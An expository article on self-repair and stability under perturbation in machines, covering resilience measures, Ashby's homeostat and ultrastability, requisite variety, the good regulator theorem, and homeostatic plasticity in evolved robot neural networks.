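# Self-repair and stability under perturbation in artificial systems

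## What it means for a machine to be stable, to recover and to repair itself

Self-repair in an artificial system means that the system restores a lost function by its own processes. It is a response to a disturbance (or perturbation), which is a change to the system's state, parts, inputs or surroundings that tends to push the system away from normal operation. Machines that correct for small disturbances are ancient. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, trace them to a water clock in Alexandria, in which a float opened a valve whenever the water dropped below its proper level. Machines that recover after one of their own parts goes wrong came much later. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave an early general theory of them in *Design for a Brain* (1952), and researchers have since looked for the same ability in robots, neural networks and language models.

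The vocabulary is inconsistent. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) reports up to 70 definitions of "resilience" alone. A thermostat is enough to show how the meanings that matter here differ.

In an example close to one of Ashby's, a thermostat holds a water bath at 37°C by making the heater work harder as the water gets colder. If something heats the bath to 40°C, we can predict that its temperature will then stay within some limits, perhaps 36°C and 40°C. But if the heater is wired backwards, so that it works harder as the water gets warmer, we can't predict any limit except one set by physical failure, such as the thermostat's solder melting.

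A bigger tank would help this bath a little, because the same splash of hot water would change the temperature less. This effect, called resistance, helps however the bath is wired, though with the wires reversed it only slows the runaway. Correct wiring helps in a different way, by returning the bath to 37° after the splash has warmed it.

Swapping the heater's reversed wires back removes the fault. Reversing the temperature sensor's wires instead would leave the fault in place but cancel its effect. Ashby's example, a gas thermostat, has six links in its loop, from the temperature of a capsule through a lever and a tap to the flame and back to the capsule. Reversing one link makes the bath unstable, and reversing any second link makes it stable again, although the machine now has two faults instead of one. This is compensation, in which other parts preserve the function while the fault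 remains. Both correcting a fault and compensating for it count as self-repair, provided the machine's own processes do the work. Ashby asked what sort of thermostat, assembled at random, could rearrange its own parts until it held its temperature, and he answered with the principle he called ultrastability.

### State, parameter, equilibrium and basin

The state of a system is the set of quantities that change as it runs. Parameters are quantities that shape those changes but stay fixed. In the bath, the temperature is the state, and the wiring, the heater's strength and the dial setting are parameters. Meyer (2015) points out in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* that the modeller decides which quantities count as state and which as parameters. The distinction still matters, because a mechanism that copes with a change in state, such as an added ice cube, may be useless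 against a change in a parameter, such as a reversed wire.

Feedback is a loop of causes in which a change in some quantity comes back round to affect that same quantity. Negative feedback opposes the change and positive feedback enlarges it. Let *x* be the number of degrees above 37, and let *k* stand for how strongly the heater responds. Close to 37°, the sound bath follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx, \qquad x(t) = x_0 e^{-kt}$$

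where *x*₀ is the initial push. Take *k* = 0.1 per minute and a push of 3°. After ten minutes 1.1° of it remains, and after twenty minutes 0.4°. Reversing the heater turns −*k* into +*k*. The same 3° then grows to 8° in ten minutes and 22° in twenty, and by half an hour the equation has the water at 97°C.

Both baths have an equilibrium at *x* = 0, a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. The reversed bath would sit at exactly 37° for ever, much as a cone can in principle balance on its point. Whether an equilibrium is stable depends on how the system behaves in the states around it. A system can also be stable without coming to rest, as many thermostats are when they settle into a small regular oscillation. A note on Ashby's work, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, suggests replacing his "equilibrium" with the modern term "attractor", which covers cycles as well as resting points.

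Ashby insisted that stability is a property of the whole system, not of its parts. Joining two stable systems can produce an unstable one, and two unstable systems can form a stable whole. Holding one variable fixed can destabilise the rest of the system. So inspecting the parts one at a time, however thoroughly, is not enough to tell whether the machine will recover.

The equation for the sound bath has an unrealistic feature: the bath comes back from a push of any size. Real machines have a point of no return. Meyer's example of a system with one is

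$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mu + x - x^3$$

where *μ* is a parameter. With *μ* = 0 there are stable equilibria at −1 and +1, and an unstable one at 0 between them. Every starting point below 0 leads to −1, and this set of starting points is the basin of attraction of −1. A system resting at −1 therefore survives any push to the right smaller than 1. If the push is very small, it shrinks to about 37% of its size (a factor of 1/*e*) in 0.5 units of time.

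When *μ* rises to 0.3, the resting state moves to −0.79 and the threshold to −0.34. The largest survivable push falls from 1 to 0.45, and the recovery time for small pushes rises from 0.5 to about 1.2. Because both measures worsen together, slow recovery from small pushes can be a warning that the system would not survive a large one. At *μ* ≈ 0.385 the left-hand resting state disappears and the system moves to the right-hand one. It stays near +1 even when *μ* is set back to 0, and returns only when *μ* falls below about −0.385. Meyer calls such a system hysteretic. A machine could therefore repair the damaged parameter perfectly and still not regain its old behaviour.

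### Essential variables and homeostasis

Physiologists were the first to face the question of which quantities are worth keeping steady. In 1878, Claude Bernard held that higher animals owe their "free and independent life" to the constancy of their internal fluids. In 1926, the American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for the stability of the organism. He took the first half from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" to allow for variation. In his figure for blood sugar, the level ordinarily varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Serious symptoms appear only at around 45, and sugar overflows into the kidneys above 180.

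A set point is the value, or the centre of the range, to which a system returns a regulated quantity. In the textbook picture of homeostasis, a thermostat-like device compares a measurement with one fixed value. Bechtel and Bich argue that this picture comes from the cyberneticists, the mid-century theorists of control in animals and machines, and is much narrower than what Bernard and Cannon had in mind. Set points can also move, as in a fever, when the body maintains a higher temperature than usual.

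Although Ashby was a cyberneticist, he followed Cannon in describing homeostasis in terms of limits. His essential variables are the closely linked quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to survive. Systolic blood pressure is one, because a man soon dies if his drops from 120 to 30, but hair length is not, because he can have his hair cut from four inches to one without harm. Homeostasis keeps the essential variables within their limits despite disturbances, usually through a good deal of activity elsewhere in the system, as when a heater varies its output to keep the temperature steady.

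An animal's species fixes its essential variables, but somebody has to choose a machine's. They might be battery charge, walking speed or the share of questions a model answers correctly, and whether the machine "recovered" depends on that choice.

### How to measure a recovery

Ecologists have argued since the 1970s over two main definitions of resilience. "Engineering resilience" usually means the speed at which a system returns to a single equilibrium, while "ecological resilience" means the size of disturbance it can take before it shifts to a different stable regime. According to *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), the ecologist C. S. Holling included resistance in engineering resilience, but later writers often dropped it and kept only the speed of return.

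Plotting a system's performance against time shows how much function it lost, how much it recovered and how long recovery took. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a common way to combine these measures, the "resilience triangle", which is built from the lost function and the recovery time. The triangle's area is the total shortfall in performance over that time.

Suppose two robots each sort 100 parcels an hour, and the same motor failure cuts each of them to 40. The first changes its movements to avoid using the dead motor, climbs steadily to 90 over three hours and stays there. The second fits itself with a spare motor and climbs steadily to 100 over ten hours. The first has recovered 50 of the 60 parcels an hour it lost, or 83%, and the second has recovered all 60. During its climb the first robot falls short by an average of 35 parcels an hour, or 105 in total, and after that by 10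 an hour. The second falls short by 300 in total, all during its climb. After ten hours the first robot has the smaller total shortfall, at 175 parcels. The totals are equal at 22.5 hours, and from then on the second robot, the only one that repaired itself, has the smaller shortfall. A test that stopped after one shift would have ranked the first robot higher. *Modeling social resilience* (2023) makes the related point that a system may look recovered on a scale of days and lose the ability to recover over decades.

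To find the remaining number, the largest survivable disturbance, an experimenter has to keep increasing the disturbance until the machine fails to recover. A performance curve from one fault doesn't show this limit. Each kind of disturbance needs its own test, since a system may survive large disturbances of one kind but only very small ones of another. The interval between disturbances also matters. If 3° shocks in the same direction hit the undamaged bath every ten minutes, the deviation never exceeds about 4.7°, but if they hit every two minutes, it builds to about 16.5°.

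### Five questions for any mechanism

Meyer organises the ecological definitions around a question from Carpenter and colleagues, "resilience of what to what?" The first two questions below come from that one, and the other three are about the machinery. The answers are for an ordinary, correctly wired thermostat.

1. What does the mechanism protect? The temperature of the water, and not the heater or the electricity bill.
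2. Against which disturbance? Draughts and splashes. A reversed wire defeats it.
3. What detects the departure? A sensor. If the sensor sticks at 37°, the bath can go cold with no response.
4. What changes in response? The heater's output. The wiring and the dial stay as they were.
5. Does the response undo the damage itself? No. If somebody leaves the lid off, the heater simply works harder for as long as the lid is off.

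The answer to the third question need not be a separate sensor. In Cannon's account, as Bechtel and Bich describe it, excess blood sugar flows into connective tissue when its concentration is high and back out when the concentration drops, without anything comparing a measurement to a target.

A thermostat warms a bath back to its set temperature after cold water is added, regardless of who added it or why. An operator who wants a cooler bath has to lower the set temperature, because the thermostat counteracts nearly every other attempt to cool the water.

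### What neural networks add

An artificial neural network is made up of many units that each do a simple calculation. A unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The units' outputs for a particular input are called activations. In the terms above, the weights are parameters and the activations are state, because a new input changes the activations but not the weights.

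Training sets a network's weights. A training program runs the network on examples, measures its error, calculates how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. The weights normally stay fixed when people use the model, so if a language model recovers halfway through an answer, the recovery has to happen in its activations or in the text it has written so far, which becomes input for each new word. A lasting change requires more training or some form of storage outside the network.

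Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head calculates how much each earlier token matters to the current one and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them, while the feed-forward block works on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. If *h* is the vector, *a* the combined output of the heads and *m* the output of the block, one layer turns *h* into *h* + *a* + *m*. This running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers take it as input, and the model computes its prediction of the next token from its final value. An experimenter can therefore remove one head's contribution,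 which is called ablation, and the rest of the sum still reaches the later layers. But those layers now receive a different vector, so their outputs can change too, sometimes in a way that partly compensates for the missing contribution.

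## Ashby's homeostat and the principle of ultrastability

An ultrastable system changes its own parameters when an essential variable leaves its limits, and stops changing them once it reaches settings that keep the variable within those limits. Ashby argued for this principle on paper, then built a machine, the homeostat, to test the argument. He finished it in March 1948.

The homeostat has four identical units, which Ashby made out of Royal Air Force bomb control units. Each unit has a magnet on a pivot on top. The machine's only purpose is to keep the four magnets near their central positions.

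### Four magnets and four switches

Each magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at either end. When the magnet turns, the wire moves along the trough and picks up a different voltage. A vacuum tube converts this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's angle. The current flows through coils in all four units, including the one it came from, and pushes on their magnets. Each magnet therefore moves under the combined push of four currents, and its movement changes the current its unit sends out.

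Every current passes through two controls before it reaches a coil, one for its direction and one for its strength. The sixteen connections have 32 controls, and an operator can set them all by hand. Under some settings the magnets move to the centre and resist being pushed away, while under others they swing outwards faster and faster.

The homeostat is ultrastable because each unit has a stepping switch that can take over its controls. Each switch has 25 positions, and each position holds a group of settings that Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's switch moves to its next position. If the magnet is still past the limit two or three seconds later, the switch moves again. The four switches together give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, the figure in *Design for a Brain*.

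The four angles and the four switch positions together determine everything that happens next, because Ashby fixed the random numbers when he wired the switches. But to somebody who could see only the magnets, the machine would seem to change its behaviour spontaneously. Ashby thought this could explain how an animal might be fully mechanical and still surprise us.

The machine has two feedback loops. Let *x*ᵢ be the angle of magnet *i*, and let *a*ᵢⱼ be the effect of unit *j* on unit *i*. If the water in the troughs provides enough friction, and we choose a convenient unit of time, the first loop is

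$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_{i1}x_1 + a_{i2}x_2 + a_{i3}x_3 + a_{i4}x_4 \qquad (i = 1, 2, 3, 4)$$

This loop runs all the time. The angles are the state and the *a*'s are the parameters. The second loop runs from the state back to the parameters:

$$\text{if } |x_i| \ge 45^\circ, \text{ replace } (a_{i1}, a_{i2}, a_{i3}, a_{i4}) \text{ with the next group on switch } i$$

Otherwise the *a*'s stay as they are. The second loop only rejects settings that have failed, and doesn't use the size or direction of the error to choose new ones.

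### One unit by hand

The behaviour of a single unit connected only to itself can be worked out with a calculator. Its equation is *dx/dt* = *ax*, and the unit is stable when *a* is negative. Here *a* = *cu*, where *u* is the value on the stepping switch and *c* is a polarity, +1 or −1, that the operator controls. The numbers below are invented, but the unit behaves as Ashby's machine did.

With *u* = −0.5 per second and *c* = +1, a 5° deflection shrinks to about 1° in three seconds. Now suppose the operator pushes the magnet 5° again and reverses the polarity at the same moment, so that *c* = −1 and *a* = +0.5. Suppose too that the magnet hits a physical stop at 60° and that the switch moves every three seconds while the magnet is past 45°.

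| Time (seconds) | Switch value *u* | Feedback *a* | What the magnet does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.4 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Runs away from 5° to the 45° limit |
| 4.4 to 7.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | Continues outwards and hits the stop at 60° |
| 7.4 to 10.4 | −0.7 | +0.7 | Stays against the stop |
| From 10.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | Back within 45° in 0.7 seconds, and at about 1° after ten seconds |

The switch now stays where it is. The connection the operator reversed is still reversed, but the machine has compensated with a second reversal that cancels the first.

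If the switch values are spread evenly between −1 and +1, each has a one in two chance of giving the right sign. When each trial succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of trials needed is 1/*p*, which here is two.

Timing also matters. If the last value had been +0.05, the feedback would have had the right sign but been very weak. The magnet would have come back only to about 52° in three seconds, and the switch would have discarded a setting that worked. Ashby recognised that if the trials are too short, there is no time for success to become apparent, and if they are too long, a bad setting has time to do serious damage.

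### What Ashby tested

Ashby did the one-unit experiment on the real machine and reversed the polarity twice. After the first reversal, the first new switch position made the system stable again. After the second, three positions failed before the fourth worked.

He then connected two units. He controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to the stepping switch. When he reversed the first effect, both magnets ran away. The switch moved once and the machine was stable again, and its traces showed that the second effect had now reversed too. To see why this works, give each magnet a weak pull of its own towards the centre:

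$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -0.2x_1 + px_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -0.2x_2 + qx_1$$

The solutions grow or shrink as *e*^(*λt*), where *λ* = −0.2 ± √(*pq*). With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = −0.5, the product *pq* is negative, and the magnets swing back and forth as they settle. Reversing *q* makes *pq* = 0.25, which gives one *λ* of +0.3, so the system becomes unstable. Reversing *p* as well makes the product negative again. Because stability depends only on the product, the machine can cancel the fault without locating it.

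After he had finished the homeostat, Ashby also tried complications that he hadn't thought of while building it. In one test he took three units that were stable together and joined two of their magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move as a pair. The machine became unstable, the switches moved, and it settled. Then he lifted the fibre away, and it became unstable again. The new settings had come to rely on the fibre. I think of this as the most instructive of his tests, because

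 it exposes a cost of compensation: once a system has adapted around a fault, removing the fault is a new disturbance.

Repeated disturbances can also improve the settings. When Ashby kept switching a connection back and forth between its two polarities, the machine went on changing until it reached settings that were stable under both, and then kept them. He argued that small random disturbances have a similar effect on ultrastable systems in general. If a setting leaves the system resting close to a limit, a small disturbance will soon push it over and trigger a change, so the settings that survive tend to be those that keep the system well inside its limits. The effect extends only to the kinds of disturbance the system receives.

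Ashby used an automatic pilot to explain how ultrastability differs from ordinary stability. A correctly wired autopilot levels the plane whenever it rolls. If someone wires the ailerons in reverse, the autopilot makes any small roll bigger until the plane crashes. A homeostat in the same position would also make the roll bigger at first, but once the roll passed a limit, the homeostat would keep changing its own settings until one of them leveled the plane.

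This saves the designer a good deal of work. Ashby estimated that stabilising an ordinary linear system of 1,000 variables requires setting at least 1,000 parameters correctly, whereas an ultrastable one needs only about six items specified. The machine has to find the rest by searching, which takes time.

### Why large machines need partly independent parts

Suppose a machine has 20 parts, and each part has an even chance of being right in any given second. If all 20 have to be right in the same second, the average wait is 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. If the machine can keep each success and move on to the next part, the average wait is 40 seconds.

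| How the parts reach success | Average wait | 20 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/*p*ᴺ | 12 days | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, keeping each success | *N*/*p* | 40 seconds | 33 minutes |
| All searching at once, each keeping its success | about log₂*N* + 1.3 when *p* = ½ | 6 seconds | 11 seconds |

The example with 1,000 parts comes from Ashby. He gave lower figures for the second and third rows, about 8 minutes and half a second, but his argument still holds with the corrected figures.

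The homeostat belongs in the first row, because every magnet affects every other and a setting has to suit them all. A single magnet with random feedback is stable half the time, and two fully coupled magnets are stable a quarter of the time. Ashby tested larger arrays of random numbers by hand and concluded that big systems assembled at random are very unlikely to be stable, although he admitted that his results "prove little". He put the number of nerve cells in a human brain at ten billion, and a homeostat with that many magnets would, for practical purposes, never settle.

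Full connection causes two other problems. The homeostat can't be partly adapted, since it fails completely until the trial on which it succeeds. It also has no memory, unlike a child, who can learn two times three without forgetting two times two. If the homeostat adapts to one environment, then to a second, and then returns to the first, it usually has to search from scratch.

Dividing the machine into separate ultrastable systems solves these problems. Each part can then settle without disturbing the others, so successes accumulate. Ashby found an example in the sea anemone. If an experimenter feeds one side of its mouth bits of meat and bits of filter paper soaked in meat juice, that side learns to reject the paper after eight or ten trials. The other side still accepts the paper and has to learn separately.

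But complete separation doesn't work either, because most environments have parts that affect each other. When a learner driver who can barely keep the car straight changes gear, the car veers towards the pavement. A good driver coordinates some actions closely and keeps others from interfering. Ashby concluded that a large adaptive system needs temporary connections, so that its parts are independent some of the time and act together when necessary. He kept working on this after the book, and the index to Ashby (1956), in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, lists what he considered a better proof that the parts that learn must be separate.

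The 40-second figure assumes that each part has its own test of success and stays right when its neighbours change. A designer can't take either condition for granted because, as Ashby insisted, stability belongs to the whole system. Dividing a machine into parts speeds the search only to the extent that the problem divides in the same way.

### A homeostat on wheels

Ashby speculated about a mobile homeostat that would seek out bright light. Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, simulated one that stayed close to the original design. The simulated homeostat took longer to reach equilibrium when it had more units and less time when it had fewer internal connections, as the search-time argument predicts.

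Two units with no direct connection between them were enough. Each affected the other only by moving the robot, which changed the light falling on its sensors. In Battle's online demonstration, *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat*, a visitor can swap the robot's "eyes" after it has settled and watch whether it adapts again. Ezequiel Di Paolo had used a similar test on simulated agents with adaptive neural networks. Sometimes the robot gets stuck, and the visitor has to restart it.

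In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, Battle then built a physical version with two motors and four light sensors. The robot checked its essential variables every three seconds and drew new random settings if the light was too dim. Settings that lasted a minute counted as stable. In one successful run, the robot circled the lamp backwards, taking about 6.7 seconds per lap.

In many of the other solutions, which Battle calls "degenerate", the robot spun on the spot. Staying in one place was an easy way to keep the light constant, and the robot's essential variables didn't require it to go anywhere. The robot also had two fixed routines that aren't part of Ashby's principle. One made it reverse for a second if it hit the lamp, and the other brought it back to a set distance if it moved too far away. It tried new settings only after the routine had finished. Without these routines,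 some trials could have left it in the dark with no useful signal from its sensors.

### Requisite variety

A faster search does not help if none of the available settings works. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) addressed this problem with the law of requisite variety, which relates the number of different disturbances a regulator faces to the number of different responses it can make.

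Suppose the room can draw heat from the thermostat's water bath at any of 16 equally likely levels, and each extra level lowers the water's final temperature by 1°C. The heater has four settings, and each step up raises that temperature by 4°C. The thermostat does best by using one setting for each group of four consecutive levels. The water then ends up at 37°C, 36°C, 35°C or 34°C, depending on the level's position in its group.

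In bits, where *n* equally likely possibilities amount to log₂*n* bits, the disturbances carry 4 bits and the responses 2, which leaves 2 bits of variation in the temperature. The general form is

$$H(\text{outcomes}) \ge H(\text{disturbances}) - H(\text{responses})$$

where *H* is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to identify which possibility has occurred. To hold the bath at exactly 37° the heater would need 16 settings. It would also need a sensor that could distinguish all 16 levels. With a sensor that reports only "high" or "low", even a heater with 16 settings can use just two of them, and at least eight different temperatures remain.

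The inequality holds when, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Insulation can avoid this limit through resistance rather than regulation, by making the 16 levels of heat loss nearly equal before the heater acts.

The homeostat's 390,625 combinations come to about 18.6 bits. If every fault needed its own remedy, the machine could cancel at most 390,625 faults. In practice one setting often suits many faults, as with the single magnet, where half of all settings work. Battle links his timing results to requisite variety, but the search-time argument explains them more directly, because Ashby's law limits how well a regulator can do and doesn't determine how long it takes to find the right response.

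### Does a good regulator need a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby made a bolder claim in their paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The title became famous, but the paper's theorem is much weaker than the title implies.

In their setting, a regulator observes the state of a system and picks a response, and the state and response together fix an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes picks one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always picking the response whose outcome is already more common overall, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator may therefore vary its response to a given state only where this doesn't change the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator doesn't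 vary it at all, so its response is a function of the system's state.

That function is the "model". For the water bath, it is the rule that assigns a heater setting to each group of four heat-loss levels. The rule doesn't predict anything or describe how the bath works. If one response is best in every state, the "model" contains no information about the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. And because the proof judges regulation only by how predictable the outcome is, a heater that reliably boiled the bath would count as a perfect regulator. The mathematician John Baez is among those who have questioned whether the proof supports the paper's title.

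John Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator receives partial information about the system and must store what it will need before it is given one of many possible goals. If a thermostat's target is known in advance to be 37°, it can store a heater setting and discard everything else. If the target could be anything, it has to store its information about the heat loss. Wentworth showed that when the goals are varied enough, the least the regulator can store includes the whole probability distribution over the system's states, given the information received. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model.

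Jonathan Richens and colleagues reached a related result for AI agents in 2025. Under certain assumptions about performance, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode a predictive model of its environment in its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensory input changes. The observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem is compatible with simple machines that regulate well without any obvious model inside them. The homeostat seems to be one of these, since its second loop contains no description of the wiring, the magnets or the fault.

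### Where the principle fails

Having no model helped the homeostat cope with the glass fibre, which its designer hadn't anticipated, but it also made the search blind. A trial that nearly worked didn't help choose the next one, and each new setting was no more likely to succeed than the last. Ashby wasn't worried about such weaknesses because he wanted to copy the brain, and animals also fail when a problem has many interlocking parts. An engineer who wants a reliable machine has more reason to worry about them.

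Trials can also be fatal. With even odds on each setting and three seconds per trial, one plane in sixteen would roll further for 12 seconds as its ultrastable autopilot tried four wrong settings in a row. At low altitude, this autopilot might be no safer than an ordinary one wired backwards. The limits that trigger a change therefore have to lie well inside the limits of survival, and the danger has to build up gradually. Ashby imagined a homeostat with a powerful spring that would drag the magnets from their central positions if the machine passed through one particular state. The homeostat would not avoid that state, because nothing goes wrong until the spring is released.

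The principle doesn't determine which variables are essential. In an animal, evolution has linked damage to pain and other signals, but the link can be missing. Ashby cites a seven-year-old girl who was healthy except that she couldn't feel pain. Several times, her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. A machine's designer has to make every such link deliberately, including in recent cybernetic proposals for language-model agents. If the designer leaves out a variable that matters, it can go badly wrong without starting a search, because the machine is still within all its limits.

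## Neural networks that change their connections when they leave their working range

In a network with homeostatic plasticity, a neuron's connections change only while its activity lies outside a set range. The activity corresponds to the magnet's angle in the homeostat, and the connection weights correspond to the switch settings.

Brains seem to do something similar. *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks* (Williams, 2006) describes two of the ways they do it. When a neuron fires too little, the calcium inside it drops, and the cell adjusts the channels in its membrane until it fires more readily. A neuron can also scale all its excitatory inputs up or down together. If it has inputs of strength 2 and 4 and is firing too much, scaling by 0.75 leaves them at 1.5 and 3. The second is still twice as strong as the first, so the neuron keeps what it had learned about their relative importance. Scaling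 takes hours or days, which is too slow to disrupt moment-to-moment activity.

Brains probably need this because ordinary learning is unstable. In Hebbian learning, a connection between two neurons gets stronger when both are active. The stronger connection makes them active together more often, which strengthens it again. Left unchecked, this could drive a neuron to its maximum firing rate and keep it there. A neuron stuck at its maximum rate, or one that never fires, is saturated. Its output stays the same whatever its input, so no signal can pass through it.

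### One neuron, step by step

Most of the robot experiments use continuous-time recurrent neural networks, in which neurons feed back into one another and their activity changes smoothly. Each neuron follows

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j w_{ji} z_j + I_i, \qquad z_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(y_i+b_i)}}$$

where *y*ᵢ is the neuron's activation, *z*ᵢ is its output (between 0 and 1), *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from neuron *j*, and *I*ᵢ is the input from the sensors. The constant *τ*ᵢ determines how slowly the neuron responds, and *b*ᵢ is a fixed bias.

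Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, give several rules for changing the weights. Apart from a damping factor that keeps every weight between −8 and 8, the simplest is

$$\Delta w_{ji} = \eta_{ji}\, p_i\, z_j\, z_i$$

The factor *p*ᵢ makes the rule homeostatic. It is zero while the activation, adjusted for bias, is between −2 and 2, so the weight does not change. Outside that range *p*ᵢ is nonzero, and the weight changes at a rate that depends on *η*ⱼᵢ. With no bias, the range corresponds to outputs between 0.12 and 0.88.

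In an example with invented numbers, a neuron with no bias receives a steady output of 0.8 from neuron *j* through a weight of 2, so its activation is 1.6. A sensor then starts adding 2 to the neuron's input. Let *η* be 0.5, let *p* be minus the amount by which the activation exceeds 2, and let the neuron settle between updates.

| Stage | Weight | Activation | *p* | Next change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
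| Before the disturbance | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor adds 2 | 2.00 | 3.60 | −1.60 | −0.62 |
| After 1 update | 1.38 | 3.10 | −1.10 | −0.42 |
| After 2 updates | 0.96 | 2.76 | −0.76 | −0.29 |
| After 5 updates | 0.33 | 2.27 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| After 10 updates | 0.06 | 2.05 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

The activation slowly returns to the edge of the range, but the weight approaches zero, so neuron *j* soon has almost no effect. If *j* carried the signal that indicated the light's position to a robot, the receiving neuron has regained its stability by cutting the robot off from that signal.

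The sign of *η* also matters. With *η* = −0.5, the same disturbance makes the weight grow to its limit of 8, and the activation ends at 8.4, which saturates the neuron. Williams saw similar runaway changes in his own trials with Hebbian rules. He objects to calling such rules homeostatic plasticity in the biological sense, because homeostatic plasticity in the brain is thought to be the negative feedback that stabilizes Hebbian learning.

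Izquierdo, Aguilera and Beer (2013) studied this kind of system in *Analysis of Ultrastability in Small Dynamical Recurrent Neural Networks*. Small networks are useful because we can work out where the plasticity will stop. In the example above, with the sensor still adding 2, any weight from −5 to 0 keeps the activation within its limits, and the rule stops at the first of these weights it reaches. If the robot approaches the light only when the weight is near −3, the plasticity will stop too early, and no signal in the neuron will indicate the failure.

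With more neurons, the safe interval becomes a region with one dimension for each weight. Some parts of that region may not produce useful behaviour, so whether a robot recovers depends on which parts do and on where the changing weights enter the region.

### Swapping a robot's eyes

People who wear spectacles that distort their vision gradually learn to act normally in them. The psychologist J. G. Taylor studied this in the early 1960s and explained it using Ashby's theory. Di Paolo tried a version of the experiment on simulated robots in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000).

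Each robot had a round body, a light sensor on either side, and a small recurrent network connected to its motors. Di Paolo evolved the networks with a genetic algorithm, which copies the best-scoring networks with random changes over many generations. A robot scored well if it approached a series of lights and kept its neurons within their working range. The algorithm also selected a learning rule for each connection, which changed the connection only while the receiving neuron was firing too much or too little.

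He evolved the robots with normal vision only. He then tested their controllers on several hundred lights and discarded any whose behaviour slowly deteriorated. After that, he swapped the left and right sensors on the remaining robots.

After Di Paolo swapped their sensors, the robots at first could no longer approach the light. In most cases the swap pushed neurons out of their working range, and their connections began to change. According to Williams, about half of the stable controllers eventually approached the light again. Recovery took a long time, and that time increased roughly linearly with the robot's age at the swap. Robots also adapted to other disturbances, such as stronger sensors or motors on one side.

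The homeostat would not have shown this effect of age. Its switches don't move while it is stable, so it is no harder to readapt after a week of stability than after a minute. Something in Di Paolo's robots must have kept changing while they behaved normally.

### Why neural stability brought the behaviour back

The robots had no measure of whether they were approaching the light. Only a neuron's activity could start or stop the changes in connections. In principle, a robot could have ended up in the dark with all its neurons within their working range.

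Di Paolo's explanation was that evolution had linked approaching the light to keeping the neurons stable. The score rewarded both, so evolution could settle on networks whose neurons were stable because of the input that approaching a light produces. If the robot stops approaching the light, its input changes and pushes the neurons out of range. The connections then keep changing until the robot finds some way of approaching the light that restores the sort of input that keeps its neurons in range.

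The scoring rewarded stability together with success, but it did not reward instability after failure, because the robots never experienced inverted vision while they were evolving. A network whose neurons always stayed in range would have scored just as well. Evolution produced the link between failure and instability as a by-product in some robots and not in others, which may be why only about half recovered.

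This also makes the robots' "essential variables" rather different from an animal's. A robot doesn't die if a neuron saturates. Di Paolo (2006) raised the general problem himself in his lecture slides *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asking how a truly essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the organism, and in what sense it is essential if it can. In his experiment, the neurons' activity works more like a warning signal, which is useful only if evolution has connected it to the right thing.

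Santos and colleagues deliberately linked a network's stability to whether the agent reached a light. They evolved a three-neuron agent whose sensors swapped back and forth every 250 seconds for 15,000 seconds. With inverted vision, agents earned points in the first half of their lives for being unstable and missing the light, and in the second half for being stable and reaching it. With normal vision, they had to do well throughout.

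The best agent's score under inverted vision started near zero and improved steadily over about 10,000 seconds, or twenty periods of inversion. Santos and colleagues ran the agent 10,000 times to check this. Its behaviour started to improve before its neurons were back in their working range, because their activations were already moving towards the limits of that range, which helped the agent steer. The stability score could rise only once the activations had crossed back into the range.

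By the end, the agent could handle both normal and inverted vision, and swapping the sensors caused no further instability. A single set of weights produced one pattern of activity with normal vision and another with inverted vision, much as the homeostat eventually found settings that worked under both polarities of a connection. The activity under normal vision had also changed, although the agent's behaviour looked much the same. This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but only for a disturbance that the agent's ancestors had met in every generation. Di Paolo's robots recovered less reliably from a disturbance that was new to them.

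### How much did the robots relearn?

Williams doubts that Di Paolo's robots relearned left and right. A robot can approach a light with only one sensor if it moves forwards in loops. Before the sensor swap, the robots used both sensors and travelled smoothly, but the ones that recovered travelled in loops. They may have found a way of moving that hardly depends on which sensor is which. That still counts as compensation, since the robot reaches the light, but it is a poor model of a person learning to see through inverting spectacles.

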